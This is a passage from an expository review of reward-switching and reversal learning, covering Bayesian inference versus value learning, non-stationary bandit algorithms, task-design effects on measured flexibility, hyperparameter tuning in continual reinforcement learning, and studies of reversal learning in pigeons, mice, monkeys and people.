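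Raising the learning rate doesn't remove the difficulty. If the agent updates both values and its learning rate is above 0.5, it switches after a single error, which is perfect when rewards are certain. But when the two options are rewarded 80% and 20% of the time, a learning rate close to 1 makes the agent abandon the better option after almost every unlucky trial. A low rate averages out the bad luck but delays the switch, so a fixed rate has to compromise between stability and speed.

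The filter avoids that compromise because the effect of a loss depends on the current belief. In the row for h = 0.01, successive losses lower the belief by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. The first loss is probably bad luck, and the third makes a switch the more likely explanation. The steps of the value update shrink instead, from 0.1 to 0.09 to 0.081, because each loss produces a smaller prediction error than the one before.

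Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) tested this difference in mice in *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*. The mice poked their noses into one of two ports for water. The active port gave water on 90 per cent of pokes and the other never did, and each poke at the active port had a 30 per cent chance of making the other port active instead. Because only the active port gave water, one reward proved that the port had been active, and ten rewards carried no more information than one. An agent that infers the context should therefore leave after the same number of consecutive failures however many rewards came before, whereas an agent that averages rewards should stay longer after more of them. The mice stayed longer after more rewards in the first days of training, but by the end the number of rewards made no difference to when they left.

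### Why a shrinking learning rate erases the switch

Proofs that value learning converges usually require the learning rate to shrink over time, so that random fluctuations average out. In *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Amiri and Magnússon (2025) study ordinary temporal-difference learning, the value update with its term for the next state, when a hidden context keeps changing. They assume that the agent's policy stays fixed and that the context follows a Markov chain, so the probability of each next context depends only on the current one. The chain can reach every context from every other and does not settle into a fixed cycle. The learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

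Under these conditions, the values converge with probability one to

v = (I − γ Σ π(c) P_c)⁻¹ Σ π(c) r_c

Here π(c) is the long-run fraction of time spent in context c, and P_c and r_c are that context's transition probabilities and rewards. The formula is the standard one for a fixed environment, except that averages over contexts replace the true dynamics and rewards.

Suppose that switches in the picture task come at random and each category is the rewarded one a third of the time. An agent that samples all three categories under a fixed policy, with a shrinking learning rate, will end up giving dogs, boats and chairs a value of 1/3 each. These values are correct long-run averages, but they don't help the agent choose because they are all equal. An agent that relied on them would be rewarded on a third of trials, the same as guessing, and a further switch would barely change them. Amiri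 and Magnússon also prove that Q-learning, a related method that learns the value of each action, converges to the best policy for the averaged environment. In the picture task, that policy does no better than guessing, because every policy that ignores recent outcomes is rewarded on a third of trials.

A constant learning rate prevents this if it is high enough for the block length. In a simulated radio network, Amiri and Magnússon set the rate at 0.01 and found that the values stayed close to the average. In blocks of 50 trials, an agent that updated a value on every trial at that rate would move it only 39 per cent of the way to its new target before the next switch. At a rate of 0.2, the agent would move it nearly all the way.

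Amiri and Magnússon justify averaging with a proof that, in the worst case, no method can infer the hidden context better than guessing. The proof constructs an environment in which the context changes at random on every step and does not affect the states the agent sees, and it excludes rewards from the history used for inference. In a reward-switching task, by contrast, the context lasts for many trials and the rewards are what reveal it.

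### Bounds for agents that know less

The filter starts with a list of the possible contexts and their probabilities. In bandit theory, researchers study how well an agent can do without that list. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, with unknown average payoffs. Its regret is the expected reward it loses compared with always playing the arm that is best at that moment. When a correct choice always earns 1 and an error always earns 0, regret is the expected number of errors.

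Exploration matters more in a general bandit than in the two-option example, because one arm can improve while the others stay the same, and the agent will not find out unless it tries that arm. In the two-option example, with reward probabilities of 80% and 20%, a win on A and a loss on B are equally strong evidence that A is better, so the perfect agent learns equally from either option.

When payoffs don't change, good algorithms keep regret to the order of log T over T trials. A standard one, UCB (upper confidence bound), plays the arm with the highest plausible payoff, calculated as the arm's average so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent plays it more. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied bounded payoffs that stay constant for a while and then change abruptly at unknown times. They proved that no policy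 can guarantee regret below the order of √T once changes are possible, even if there are only two. They also showed that UCB's worst-case regret is then at least of the order of T/log T. UCB keeps regret low under fixed payoffs by trying an inferior arm only about log T times in T trials, but this means that the arm can become the best for a long stretch before UCB tries it again.

To adapt to changes, discounted UCB gives older rewards exponentially less weight, much as a constant learning rate does, and sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent plays. When memory is set using advance knowledge of T and the number of changes, Υ, sliding-window UCB has regret of the order of √(ΥT log T). The regret of discounted UCB is larger by a factor of √(log T).

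One of their simulations had three arms and 10,000 trials. The first arm paid 50 per cent of the time, the second 30 per cent, and the third 40 per cent, except between trials 3,000 and 5,000, when the third paid 90 per cent. Standard UCB found the improved arm quickly because it had played that arm so little that its estimate of the arm's value was still uncertain. When the payoff dropped back, UCB took a very long time to return to the first arm because new results had to outweigh about 2,000 trials of good ones. Both forgetful versions adjusted quickly.

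If switches occur at a constant rate r per trial, regret grows in proportion to T, and Garivier and Moulines' bound for the window version is of the order of T√(−r log r). For a switch every 50 trials, that expression gives 0.28 errors per trial before any constant factor, compared with 0.03 for a perfect agent with three categories and deterministic rewards. The bound is far too loose to serve as a target score because it has to cover noisy rewards and arms that change independently, but it does show how the difficulty grows with the number of changes.

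### Forgetting or detecting

A forgetful agent constantly discards old rewards, even during long stable periods when they are still informative. An agent can instead keep all rewards until a statistical test indicates a change, and then start again. This gives it more precise estimates between changes, but it needs a threshold that balances false alarms against delayed detection.

An agent that detects changes also doesn't need to know in advance how many there will be. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) introduced AdSwitch, the first algorithm to achieve a nearly optimal regret bound without knowing that number. Its regret is of the order of √(KST), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of changes plus one. *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a joint summary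 with a second team, explains how AdSwitch checks for changes without adding much regret. Confirming that an arm's average payoff has moved by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² plays, so small changes take many more plays to detect than large ones. But the agent can safely miss a rise of 0.1 in an arm that is 0.3 worse than the best one, because the arm is still inferior. AdSwitch therefore schedules short runs of extra plays at random for each rejected arm, and matches the length of each run to the size of change it is meant to detect.

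*A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazic, 2022) points out that the number of changes can overstate a problem's difficulty, because a change in an inferior arm that stays inferior should hardly affect a good algorithm. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2021) proves bounds that depend only on significant shifts, which can be much rarer than changes overall. In the task with dogs, boats and chairs, every switch makes the best option worthless, so counting only significant shifts would not reduce the total.

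*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends change detection to tasks with many steps, where the dynamics can change as well as the rewards. It wraps a detector around any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. At regular intervals, the agent spends a whole episode choosing actions at random. The wrapper withholds the data from these episodes from the learner and uses them to test whether the average reward, or the chance of reaching each next state, has shifted for any combination of state, action and step. When it detects a shift, it resets the learner and clears the test data.

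Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a finite number of states, DARLING's regret grows at the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, even when the number of changes is unknown. The proof assumes that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes are far enough apart to detect. In ten simulated environments, with 50,000 episodes and up to 659 changes on average, DARLING collected more reward than every method it was compared with, although almost all the experiments violated those assumptions. Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in the regret proof of MASTER, the leading earlier method of this kind, and calculate that its detector would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before it could trigger in such tasks.

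DARLING's generality would be wasteful in the picture task. A single unrewarded dog proves that the reward has moved, but the wrapper would ignore it unless it fell in a probing episode. Resetting the whole learner would also erase the representation that the network had learned from the photographs, when only the readout needs to change. When the reward returned to dogs, the agent would have to relearn their value from scratch, whereas the filter keeps "dogs are rewarded" on its list of contexts and needs only enough evidence to select it.

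## How do block length, random switches and other design choices change what is measured?

Two agents can earn the same average reward while recovering from switches at very different speeds. Suppose both choose between dogs and boats in blocks of 50 trials, and the right choice always earns a reward. The quick agent changes its choice after one error but keeps exploring, so it picks the wrong option on every seventh trial after that. The slow agent picks the old option eight times after each switch and then makes no more errors. Both make eight errors per block, so both are right on 84 per cent of trials.

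The tie holds only at that block length:

| Trials per block | Quick agent (% correct) | Slow agent (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80 | 47 |
| 50 | 84 | 84 |
| 150 | 85 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 86 | 99.9 |

An agent has to recover quickly after each switch to earn much reward in short blocks, but in long blocks its average performance depends almost entirely on the trials after it has recovered. In blocks of 10,000 trials, an agent that made 500 errors after every switch and no others would still be right on 95 per cent of trials.

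### Measures of recovery

Because the average can hide the recovery, researchers also use measures that focus on the trials after a switch. One is trials to criterion, the number of trials an agent takes to meet a set standard. *Brief Report*, a feasibility study of a reversal task for people with autism, sets the standard at 8 correct choices in 10 consecutive trials. By that standard, the quick agent needs 10 trials and the slow agent needs 16. The gap looks modest because meeting the criterion takes at least eight correct trials for either agent.

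Perseverative errors separate the two agents better (one versus eight), but the count depends on when the experimenter stops classing errors as perseverative. Suppose an agent's first twelve choices after a switch from dogs to boats are dog, dog, dog, boat, dog, dog, boat, dog and then four boats. *Alterations in the functional neural circuitry supporting flexible choice behavior* counts an error as perseverative only if it comes before the first choice of the new correct option. That rule gives three perseverative errors and three failures to maintain the new choice, which other researchers call regressive errors. Nilsson and colleagues note that some studies instead count every error made while the agent still chooses the old option most of the time. If the experimenter applies that rule to sets of four trials, all six errors are perseverative.

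Nilsson and colleagues also question the usual view that early errors reflect attachment to the old option and late errors reflect trouble learning the new one. The old option remains available throughout, so its history can affect late choices too.

The lose-shift rate is the share of losses after which the agent changes its choice. It is 100 per cent for the quick agent and 12.5 per cent for the slow one, which changes its choice after only one of its eight losses. The win-stay rate is the share of wins after which the agent repeats its choice. *The development of FEDUPP*, which describes software for analysing mouse experiments, calculates both rates separately for the first and last ten food pellets of each block. This separation is useful when rewards are uncertain, because a loss late in a block is more likely to be bad luck than an early one, so an agent that tracks the context should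 shift less often after it.

Reward lost per switch puts a price on the recovery. If r* is the expected reward of the best choice and rₜ that of the agent's choice on trial t of the block, the loss over a block of n trials is

Σ (r* − rₜ) − nℓ

where ℓ is the agent's average loss per trial once it has settled. Subtracting nℓ removes errors that the agent would have made without a switch. The slow agent loses 8 rewards per switch and the quick agent 8 − 50/7 = 0.9, even though their averages are equal.

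### Block length

Learners also adjust to the block length they have met before. Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Learning task rule updating strategies requires extensive practice*, gave students a card-sorting task in which the rule changed every 10 trials with one background picture and every 30 with another. The students switched rules more often in the fast blocks. After a single session of training, the researchers changed the rule every 20 trials with both pictures, and the students behaved the same with each.

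After four days of training, the students still changed rules equally often against the two backgrounds, but a learning model fitted to their choices showed stronger updating after negative feedback against the background where changes had once been frequent. How quickly a person recovers in one block can therefore depend partly on earlier blocks, so an experimenter who compares two groups has to give both the same earlier blocks.

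Published block lengths range from 10 trials to 500,000 steps. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) swapped the rewards of some items every 150,000 steps in Jelly Bean World, a grid of coloured items. An experiment in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022) swapped the values of green and red items (+1 and −1) every 500,000 steps.

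| Task | Learner | Block length | What counts as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (Xu and colleagues) | People | 10, 20 or 30 trials | One choice |
| Made-up words (*Abstract representational geometry*) | Language models | 15 to 32 trials | One answer |
| Two food ports (*The development of FEDUPP*) | Mice | 25 pellets | One reward |
| Midsession reversal (described below) | Pigeons, starlings | Usually 40 trials | One choice |
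| Dogs, boats and chairs (Blakeman and Mareschal) | Deep network | 50 trials | One choice |
| Left or right at 80/20 (Lebedeva and colleagues) | Mice | 125 to 175 trials | One choice |
| Jelly Bean World (Mesbahi and colleagues) | Deep network | 150,000 steps | One move |
| Coloured objects (*Forager*) | Deep network | 250,000 steps | One move |
| Green and red items (*Reactive Exploration*) | Deep network | 500,000 steps | One move |

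These numbers do not show that a network needs 10,000 times as long as a person. Each trial is a complete choice with an outcome, but many moves across a grid bring no reward and so give no evidence about the contingency. A student sorting cards also starts out able to tell colours from shapes and knowing that the rule may change, whereas a deep network usually starts with random weights and must learn to see and move during the same run.

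Some of the delay comes from the training method. Many deep agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they sample at random. One of the buffers that Mesbahi and colleagues tried in Jelly Bean World held 100,000 steps. With that buffer, an agent would train partly on the old rewards for the first two-thirds of each block.

A fairer comparison might divide the time a learner takes to recover by the time it took to learn the original discrimination. Zentall (2020), in *The midsession reversal task*, traces this idea to the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who wanted to compare species without penalising those with poor eyesight or little appetite for the reward. The ratio removes only some of the differences between learners. Zentall points out that in fish it also depends on how the experimenter delivers the food.

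### Switches at a fixed time

If a switch always comes at the same point, an agent can predict it instead of reacting to it. In the midsession reversal task, for example, each session has 80 trials, and choosing one colour is rewarded for the first 40 and choosing the other for the last 40. A subject that keeps choosing the first colour until that choice goes unrewarded, and then changes to the other, makes one error per session.

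According to Zentall's review, people typically learn to do this and rats come close. Pigeons, however, start choosing the second colour well before the reversal and keep choosing the first well after it. In one experiment, ten pigeons averaged about 70 per cent correct over the five trials before the reversal and about 55 per cent over the five after it. They still averaged 91 per cent over the whole session because they made few errors far from the reversal.

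Pigeons appear to time the session. *Midsession Reversal Task with Variable Trial Spacings* (Salinas, Vasconcelos and Machado, 2025) summarises the evidence. When experimenters doubled the pause between trials, pigeons switched to the other colour after about 20 trials instead of 40, at roughly the same elapsed time. But when experimenters halved the pause, pigeons switched at about trial 45 to 55, earlier than the trial 80 that pure timing would predict. When Robert Cook and Hara Rosen inserted gaps of 10 and 20 minutes before the reversal, the switch moved by only four and eight trials, a quarter of the predicted amount.

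Soares, Pinto and Machado (2023), in *Giving time a chance in the midsession reversal task*, suggest that halving the pause introduced a new cue. A bird following its internal clock would keep choosing the first colour after trial 40 and meet a long run of failures not seen in training. Later tests removed those failures by continuing to reward the first colour. Salinas and colleagues report that pigeons then switched 1.89 times as late as in training, close to the predicted factor of two.

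Pigeons still time the reversal when it moves from session to session. In another experiment the reversal came after trial 10, 25, 40, 55 or 70, equally often. The birds made errors on 13.7, 10.0, 9.6, 11.6 and 21.8 per cent of trials respectively, so they did best when the reversal fell in the middle. When it came after trial 70, they were wrong on about half of the five trials before it. They seem to have learned the average time of the reversal and relied on it even though it was a poor guide. People given a shorter version with a variable reversal switched after a single error.

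Other changes to the design weakened the timing strategy:

- In *Pigeons perform poorly on a midsession reversal task without rigid temporal regularity*, the colour that paid first varied between sessions. The birds no longer changed early, and the spacing of trials had little effect on them, but they made more errors overall.
- Salinas and colleagues trained 14 starlings with pauses of varying length. The birds' changeover moved in the direction that timing predicts when the average pause changed, but not as far. Some choice patterns fitted timing, while others fitted trial counting or a response to recent outcomes. *Temporal and nontemporal control in a midsession reversal task* reports similar results in pigeons.
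- With left and right as the options and only 1.5 seconds between trials, pigeons came close to the one-error strategy, according to Zentall. He suggests that the short pause let them repeat one movement until it stopped paying.

The last result suggests that pigeons can use recent outcomes, so a poor score in the standard task is not good evidence that they can't. Anticipation also distorts the measures of recovery. A bird that has partly stopped choosing the first colour before the reversal will make fewer perseverative errors after it, so it would look more flexible than a bird that waited for evidence of the change.

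### Switches at random, or after success

Experimenters often draw the block length at random from a range, such as the 15 to 32 trials in the task with made-up words. If every length in that range is equally likely, a switch cannot happen before the end of trial 15. The chance of a switch is 1 in 18 after trial 15 and rises to 1 in 2 after trial 31, and a switch is certain after trial 32. An agent that counts trials can exploit this, as the ideal observer of Lebedeva and colleagues did.

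With a constant hazard rate, a switch is equally likely after every trial, so an agent gains nothing by counting trials, but block lengths vary widely. At a hazard rate of 2 per cent, blocks average 50 trials, but 18 per cent end within 10 trials and 5 per cent run past 150. A slow agent may not have recovered from one switch when the next arrives, so the experimenter cannot assume that the agent had mastered the task before each switch.

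Switching only after subjects meet a performance criterion ensures that they have all reached the same standard. But some need more practice than others to reach it, and the overtraining experiments found that practice can itself affect reversal. Fast learners experience more switches in a session, so they have more chances to learn that switches happen. Because success triggers the switch, a subject could also learn to expect one after a run of wins.

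A lenient criterion also allows guessers to pass. With two options, a subject choosing at random has a 5.5 per cent chance of getting at least 8 out of any 10 trials right. *Brief Report* allows up to 50 trials per phase. A guesser would have a 25 per cent chance of passing in five separate sets of 10, and the actual chance is higher because any 10 trials in a row count. Subjects who fail the first phase never reach the reversal, so the reversal scores come only from those who passed.

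If the block instead ends after 25 pellets, a mouse that makes many errors needs more pokes to earn the pellets and stays in the block longer. Slow recovery then lengthens the block without lowering its total reward, so the experimenter has to look at errors or elapsed time to detect it.

### Signals, odds and the number of categories

If a light signals which category is rewarded, a trained agent can adapt to a switch without making any errors. The task then measures whether the agent can change its choices, but doesn't require it to detect the switch. Durstewitz and colleagues compare such tasks to machine-learning benchmarks that give the network the identity of each new task. Experimenters can run the same agent with and without the signal, and attribute the extra errors in the unsignalled version to the need to detect the switch.

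Learners may also combine signals with other regularities. The pigeons in *Cognitive flexibility and dual processing in pigeons* (2018) used both an internal timer and contextual cues in a 60-trial session with a reversal halfway through. A signal can also indicate how often the rule changes without indicating which rule is in force, as the background pictures used by Xu and colleagues did.

The reward odds determine how well an agent can score with a simple habit. Switching options after every loss works perfectly when there are two options and rewards are certain, but at 80/20 the agent must combine several outcomes to score highly. Xu and colleagues used 80/20 feedback for another reason, to prevent participants from counting trials to anticipate the next reward change. The noise makes counting harder because participants are unsure when the last change happened, but it does not make the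 schedule itself random.

Adding categories tests whether an agent remembers what it has ruled out. Suppose rewards are certain and an agent responds to each loss by picking at random among the other K − 1 categories. It makes K − 1 errors per switch on average, compared with K/2 for a perfect agent:

| Categories | Random change after each loss | Perfect agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
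| 10 | 9 | 5 |

With two categories the strategies give the same score. With ten, the agent that forgets its failed attempts makes nearly twice as many errors.

The task also measures something different depending on whether the newly rewarded category has been rewarded before. An agent can retrieve a stored solution if dogs and boats take turns being rewarded, but not if each switch introduces a category that has never been rewarded. Durstewitz and colleagues argue that animals' brains may use different mechanisms in the two cases, and that an animal tends to suppress an unrewarded response rather than forget it, so it can resume the response quickly when the reward returns. An agent that recovers quickly in an alternating task may therefore be resuming a suppressed response rather than relearning it. Experimenters can check this by comparing how quickly the agent recovers after the first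 switch to a category and after later switches to it.

### The cost of a wrong guess

In the picture task, a wrong choice gives a reward of 0 and the agent has to choose something. Changing that reward to −1 would not change the best strategy. The penalty matters when an agent can decline to choose, as in *ColorGrid* (2025). Two agents move around a 32 × 32 grid scattered with blocks of three colours and collect blocks by moving onto them. One colour is right and the other two are wrong, and both agents receive the reward for every block either one collects. In the version with hidden goals, the leader always knows the right colour, and the follower has to infer it from the leader's movements.

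The default chance that the right colour changes on a given step is

1/32 × 2/3 = 2.08 per cent

A new colour is drawn about once every 32 steps, with a 2/3 chance that it differs from the current one. The colour therefore changes every 48 steps on average, or between two and three times in a 128-step episode.

The researchers trained followers under three sets of payoffs, which gave a random pick a positive, zero or negative average value:

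| Right colour | Wrong colour | Average of a random pick | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −1 | (4 − 1 − 1)/3 = +0.67 | To collect every block |
| +2 | −1 | (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0 | To collect the right colour often, with some errors |
| +1 | −1 | (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33 | To collect nothing |

Only the follower with the neutral payoffs showed any sign of tracking the leader. A follower programmed to go for whichever colour the leader last collected did much better than all three. That rule requires no guessing, so the value of a random pick would matter little to an agent that had learned it.

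The payoffs matter because they affect what the follower learns first. Early in training it cannot interpret the leader's movements, so its picks are close to random. With negative payoffs, the easiest improvement is to stop picking, but then the follower gets no more rewards to help it learn what the leader's movements mean. It also cannot test a colour by guessing during an episode, because its network receives the positions of the blocks and agents but not its last reward. A wrong pick can therefore affect its behaviour only through a later weight update. The comparisons use one training run per payoff, so the exact scores may not be reliable.

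A second experiment isolated the effect of the penalty by giving both agents the right colour, so a failure could not come from trouble inferring the goal or noticing a change. With the full penalty from the start, the agents ended with a net reward of −0.7 per episode. When the penalty started at zero and rose gradually between steps 4 million and 10 million of training, they reached 48.8.

*ColorGrid* also varied the chance of a colour change per step, from 0 to 25, 50 and 75 per cent, and found no significant difference in reward. The follower did just as badly when the colour never changed, so the changes don't explain its poor performance. The paper suggests scarce rewards as one cause. Any reward-switching task needs a version without switches, because otherwise an experimenter may mistake a failure to learn the task for a failure to adapt.

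### Changing weights and tuning the agent

An experimenter must also decide whether the agent's weights can change during the test. Fixed weights isolate context inference, whereas an agent whose weights change may recover through relearning, inference or both. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice of training an agent and then freezing its weights, and argues that deployed agents should keep learning. A test with fixed weights would not measure the continued learning that such an agent relies on.

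An agent whose weights can change can still fail to adapt to reward switches if its learning rate shrinks to zero, as the proof by Amiri and Magnússon implies. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Q-learning in a switching grid world earned less reward, averaged over 250 runs, when its learning rate shrank than when the rate stayed at 0.1.

The learning rate, exploration rate and replay buffer size are hyperparameters, settings that the researcher chooses and the agent does not learn. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning usually try many combinations, run each for the agent's whole lifetime and report the best. In a switching task, they therefore choose the settings after seeing how the agent performs on every switch in the test. If the chosen learning rate happens to suit blocks of 10,000 steps, the agent will look adaptable, even though its performance is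 partly due to the researcher's tuning.

Mesbahi and colleagues propose that researchers tune an agent on only the first k per cent of its lifetime. They tested the idea with DQN, a standard agent that uses a deep network to estimate the value of each action. In one task, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its input were swapped every 10,000 steps. The full run lasted 10 million steps, but tuning used only the first 100,000, which covered about ten swaps. The agent's performance then collapsed, whichever of three rules was used to pick the best settings. A longer tuning period generally improved performance over the full run.

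Tuning on the short trial favoured settings that produced fast learning but did not keep working. It selected a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate selected by tuning over the whole lifetime. A similar problem appeared when researchers tuned a different algorithm on a short period of walking by a simulated four-legged robot, then switched the task to running halfway through the full experiment. The robot learned to walk faster than with the default settings, but it learned almost nothing after the switch.

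DQN also collapsed after short tuning in a pole-balancing task whose rules never changed, so some of these failures came from settings that were unstable over a long run, not from an inability to handle change. In the paddle task, the change affected what the agent saw but not the rewards. The closest match to a reward-switching task is Jelly Bean World, where an agent tuned on the first 20 per cent of the run, enough to see each reward arrangement once, also started well but did worse over its lifetime. Mesbahi and colleagues extended this into a general argument against lifetime tuning in *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (2025).

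Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, found the same weakness in image classifiers that learn new classes in stages. They tuned each method on one dataset and tested it on another with the same number of stages. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods failed to match their published performance.

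## How do animals and people adapt, and what changes in their brains?

Earlier reversals can prepare a rat for later ones without a researcher tuning its learning rate. Rats in mazes typically make fewer errors at later reversals in a series, and *Reversal Learning in Humans and Gerbils* (Jarvers, Brosch and colleagues, 2016) describes similar gains in people and other animals. An agent that overwrites its old values at every switch would not be expected to improve in this way. It has to unlearn the previous reward rule each time, so a long series of reversals could even slow it down.

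### Faster at the second reversal

Jarvers and colleagues tested what happens when an old rule returns. Twenty-one people heard 240 tones that were short or long and rose or fell in pitch. One combination, such as short and rising, was the target. At first, people had to press the left button for the target and the right button for every other tone, and a recorded voice told them whether they were correct. The buttons swapped roles after 80 tones and swapped back after 160. Sixteen of the 21 people reached 80 per cent correct in every phase, and they reached it sooner after the second reversal than after the first.

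Gerbils learned a similar task to avoid a mild foot shock. When they heard one of two tones, rising or falling, they had to cross to the other side of a box within six seconds. Fifteen of the 18 gerbils learned all three phases, and they too adapted faster after the second reversal.

The subjects may have gained because they remembered the first contingency and returned to it, or because they learned from the first reversal that reversals happen. The design can't separate these explanations, because the second reversal was also the first return to an old contingency. The human subjects had a further clue, since each reversal came right after a 20-second pause.

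A simulation supports the first explanation. Jarvers and colleagues trained a single neural network on the tone task, and a larger one with three "expert" subnetworks that switched between experts when prediction errors suddenly rose. Among the runs that learned every phase, the single network was no faster at the second reversal than at the first. The network with experts was faster because it could go back to the expert that had learned the original contingency. Storing old contingencies is therefore enough to produce the gain. The simulation doesn't rule out the second explanation, however, because the single network had no memory of recent trials and so could not have learned to expect reversals.

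Mice provide evidence for the second explanation. In *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Samborska, Butler and colleagues gave mice a series of reversal problems with the same structure but different physical layouts. The mice improved from one problem to the next. The right answers in an old layout didn't apply to a new one, so the mice must have carried over something more general about how the problems worked.

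### Where people look after a switch

When a task has only two options, a learner that abandons one has only the other to try. *Exploration behavior after reversals is predicted by STN-GPe synaptic plasticity* (Maith, Baladron and colleagues, 2023) used five options to study how people search after a reversal. On each trial, participants had 400 milliseconds to look at one of five circles, only one of which was rewarded. The rewarded position changed without warning, usually after about eight correct choices in a row. In one version, two positions were never rewarded after an initial practice phase, and participants were not told this.

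The formula for a perfect agent with certain rewards gives 2.5 errors per switch if the agent considers all five positions, and 1.5 if it knows that only three can be rewarded. The ten participants averaged 2.24 over the whole experiment, which suggests that they learned to narrow the search. Not counting the error that revealed each switch, their errors fell from about 1.5, the value expected from searching all the positions, to about 0.5, the value expected from searching only the three rewarded ones. The decline was gradual, which Maith and colleagues take as a sign that people did not suddenly work out a rule.

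Ten other people did a version in which the two poor positions gave rewards a quarter as often as each of the others. They averaged 2.63 errors per switch and showed no measurable preference for the better positions. An ideal observer would have cut its search errors from 1.5 to 0.86, a smaller reduction than in the first version, and ten people are too few to rule out a weak preference.

Maith and colleagues compared these results with a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Before testing anyone on the first version, they had used the model to predict that people would learn to avoid positions that were never rewarded. The model stored this preference in the connections between two parts of the basal ganglia, separately from information about which position was currently correct. When the researchers froze those connections, the preference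 no longer developed.

The model also suggests why rare rewards might prevent the preference from forming. A reward at a position that is seldom rewarded is unexpected, so it produces a large prediction error and a large change in the connections, which makes up for its rarity. This explanation is weaker evidence than the first prediction, because the researchers adjusted the model after seeing the results of the second version. The model was also slower than people to leave the old position. In the first version, it made 3.84 errors per switch, while people made 2.24. It could leave only by gradually changing its connections, whereas people mostly seem to have dropped the old position at once.

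### Learning rates in volatile periods

People also change how much weight they give to each outcome. In 2007, Timothy Behrens and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two options. During a stable period, one option was correct 75 per cent of the time. During a volatile period, the better option was correct 80 per cent of the time and switched every 30 or 40 trials. The learning rates that best fitted people's choices were higher in the volatile period. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, followed the estimated volatility.

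A higher learning rate suits frequent switches because it shortens the agent's memory. An outcome from ten trials ago counts 35 per cent as much as the latest one when the learning rate is 0.1 (0.9¹⁰), but only 3 per cent as much when it is 0.3 (0.7¹⁰).

A higher fitted learning rate does not prove that people raise a learning rate. The Bayesian filter has no learning rate, but a loss lowers its belief in the current option further when the hazard rate is higher. A researcher who fitted the simple value update to the filter's choices would therefore find a higher learning rate in the volatile period. Distinguishing gradual value learning from context inference requires a task in which they lead to different choices.

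### Three rules and two speeds

*Fast rule switching and slow rule updating in a perceptual categorization task* describes such a task. Two monkeys saw shapes that ranged from a "bunny" to a "tee" and from red to green, and answered by looking at one of four corners of a screen. One of three rules applied in each block:

| Rule | What matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shape | Bunny: upper left. Tee: lower right |
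| 2 | Colour | Red: upper right. Green: lower left |
| 3 | Colour | Green: upper left. Red: lower right |

Rules 1 and 3 used the same diagonal of the screen, and Rule 2 used the other one. Every switch was to or from Rule 2, so the diagonal changed each time. A flash signalled each switch but did not show which rule came next.

The monkeys found the right diagonal almost at once. Monkey S nearly always tried Rule 2's diagonal first. If that was wrong, it switched to the other diagonal within five trials in about 95 per cent of blocks. It took much longer to choose the right corner on that diagonal. After 50 trials, it was right 77 per cent of the time under Rule 1 and 78 per cent under Rule 3. Under Rule 2, it reached 91 per cent within 20 trials.

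The researchers fitted three models to these choices. A value-learning model relearned in every block which corner went with which colour or shape. An inference model had all three rules built in and inferred only which one was in force. A hybrid model inferred the diagonal but kept a single set of values for each diagonal and updated them gradually. The table compares the models' choices with Monkey S's. The last two rows cover the first 50 trials of Rule 1 and Rule 3 blocks.

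| Per cent of blocks or trials | Monkey S | Value learning | Inference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagonal within five trials of a switch to Rule 1 | 97 | 58 | 89 | 91 |
| Correct when Rules 1 and 3 require the same answer | 94 | 45 | 75 | 92 |
| Correct when they require opposite answers | 57 | 62 | 72 | 61 |

Value learning was too slow to find which diagonal pair of corners was in use. The inference model found the pair quickly but did not reproduce the large gap in accuracy between images that keep the same answer when the rule switches and images whose answer changes. For example, a green bunny belongs in the upper left under both Rule 1 and Rule 3, while a red bunny belongs in the upper left under one rule and the lower right under the other. The hybrid model uses the same values for both rules, so after a switch it still gets the green bunny right but has to relearn the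 answer for the red one. The monkey's errors followed the same pattern.

Colour judgments gave further evidence against pure inference. Rules 2 and 3 both depend on colour, so a monkey that knew both rules should have judged ambiguous colours equally well under each. In the first 50 trials of a block, Monkey S judged these colours 28 percentage points more accurately under Rule 2 than under Rule 3. The inference model produced a gap of 4 points, and the hybrid model produced a gap of 26 points.

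The monkeys seem to have merged two contexts into one, much as a network can merge boats and chairs when only dogs are rewarded. The design may explain this, since Rule 2 came up twice as often as either of the other rules, and no rule paired shape with the second diagonal. The researchers think that different training might have led the monkeys to store all three rules. They also note that sharing a diagonal might itself cause interference, even if a signal identified the rule on every trial. Because a flash announced each switch, the experiment reveals little about how monkeys detect switches.

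### Models learned from the choices themselves

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to predict an individual animal's next choice, instead of comparing three models, which can only show which of the three is best. A recurrent network carries information from one trial to the next in the activity of its units. These networks had only one to four units, few enough for the researchers to work out what each network had learned.

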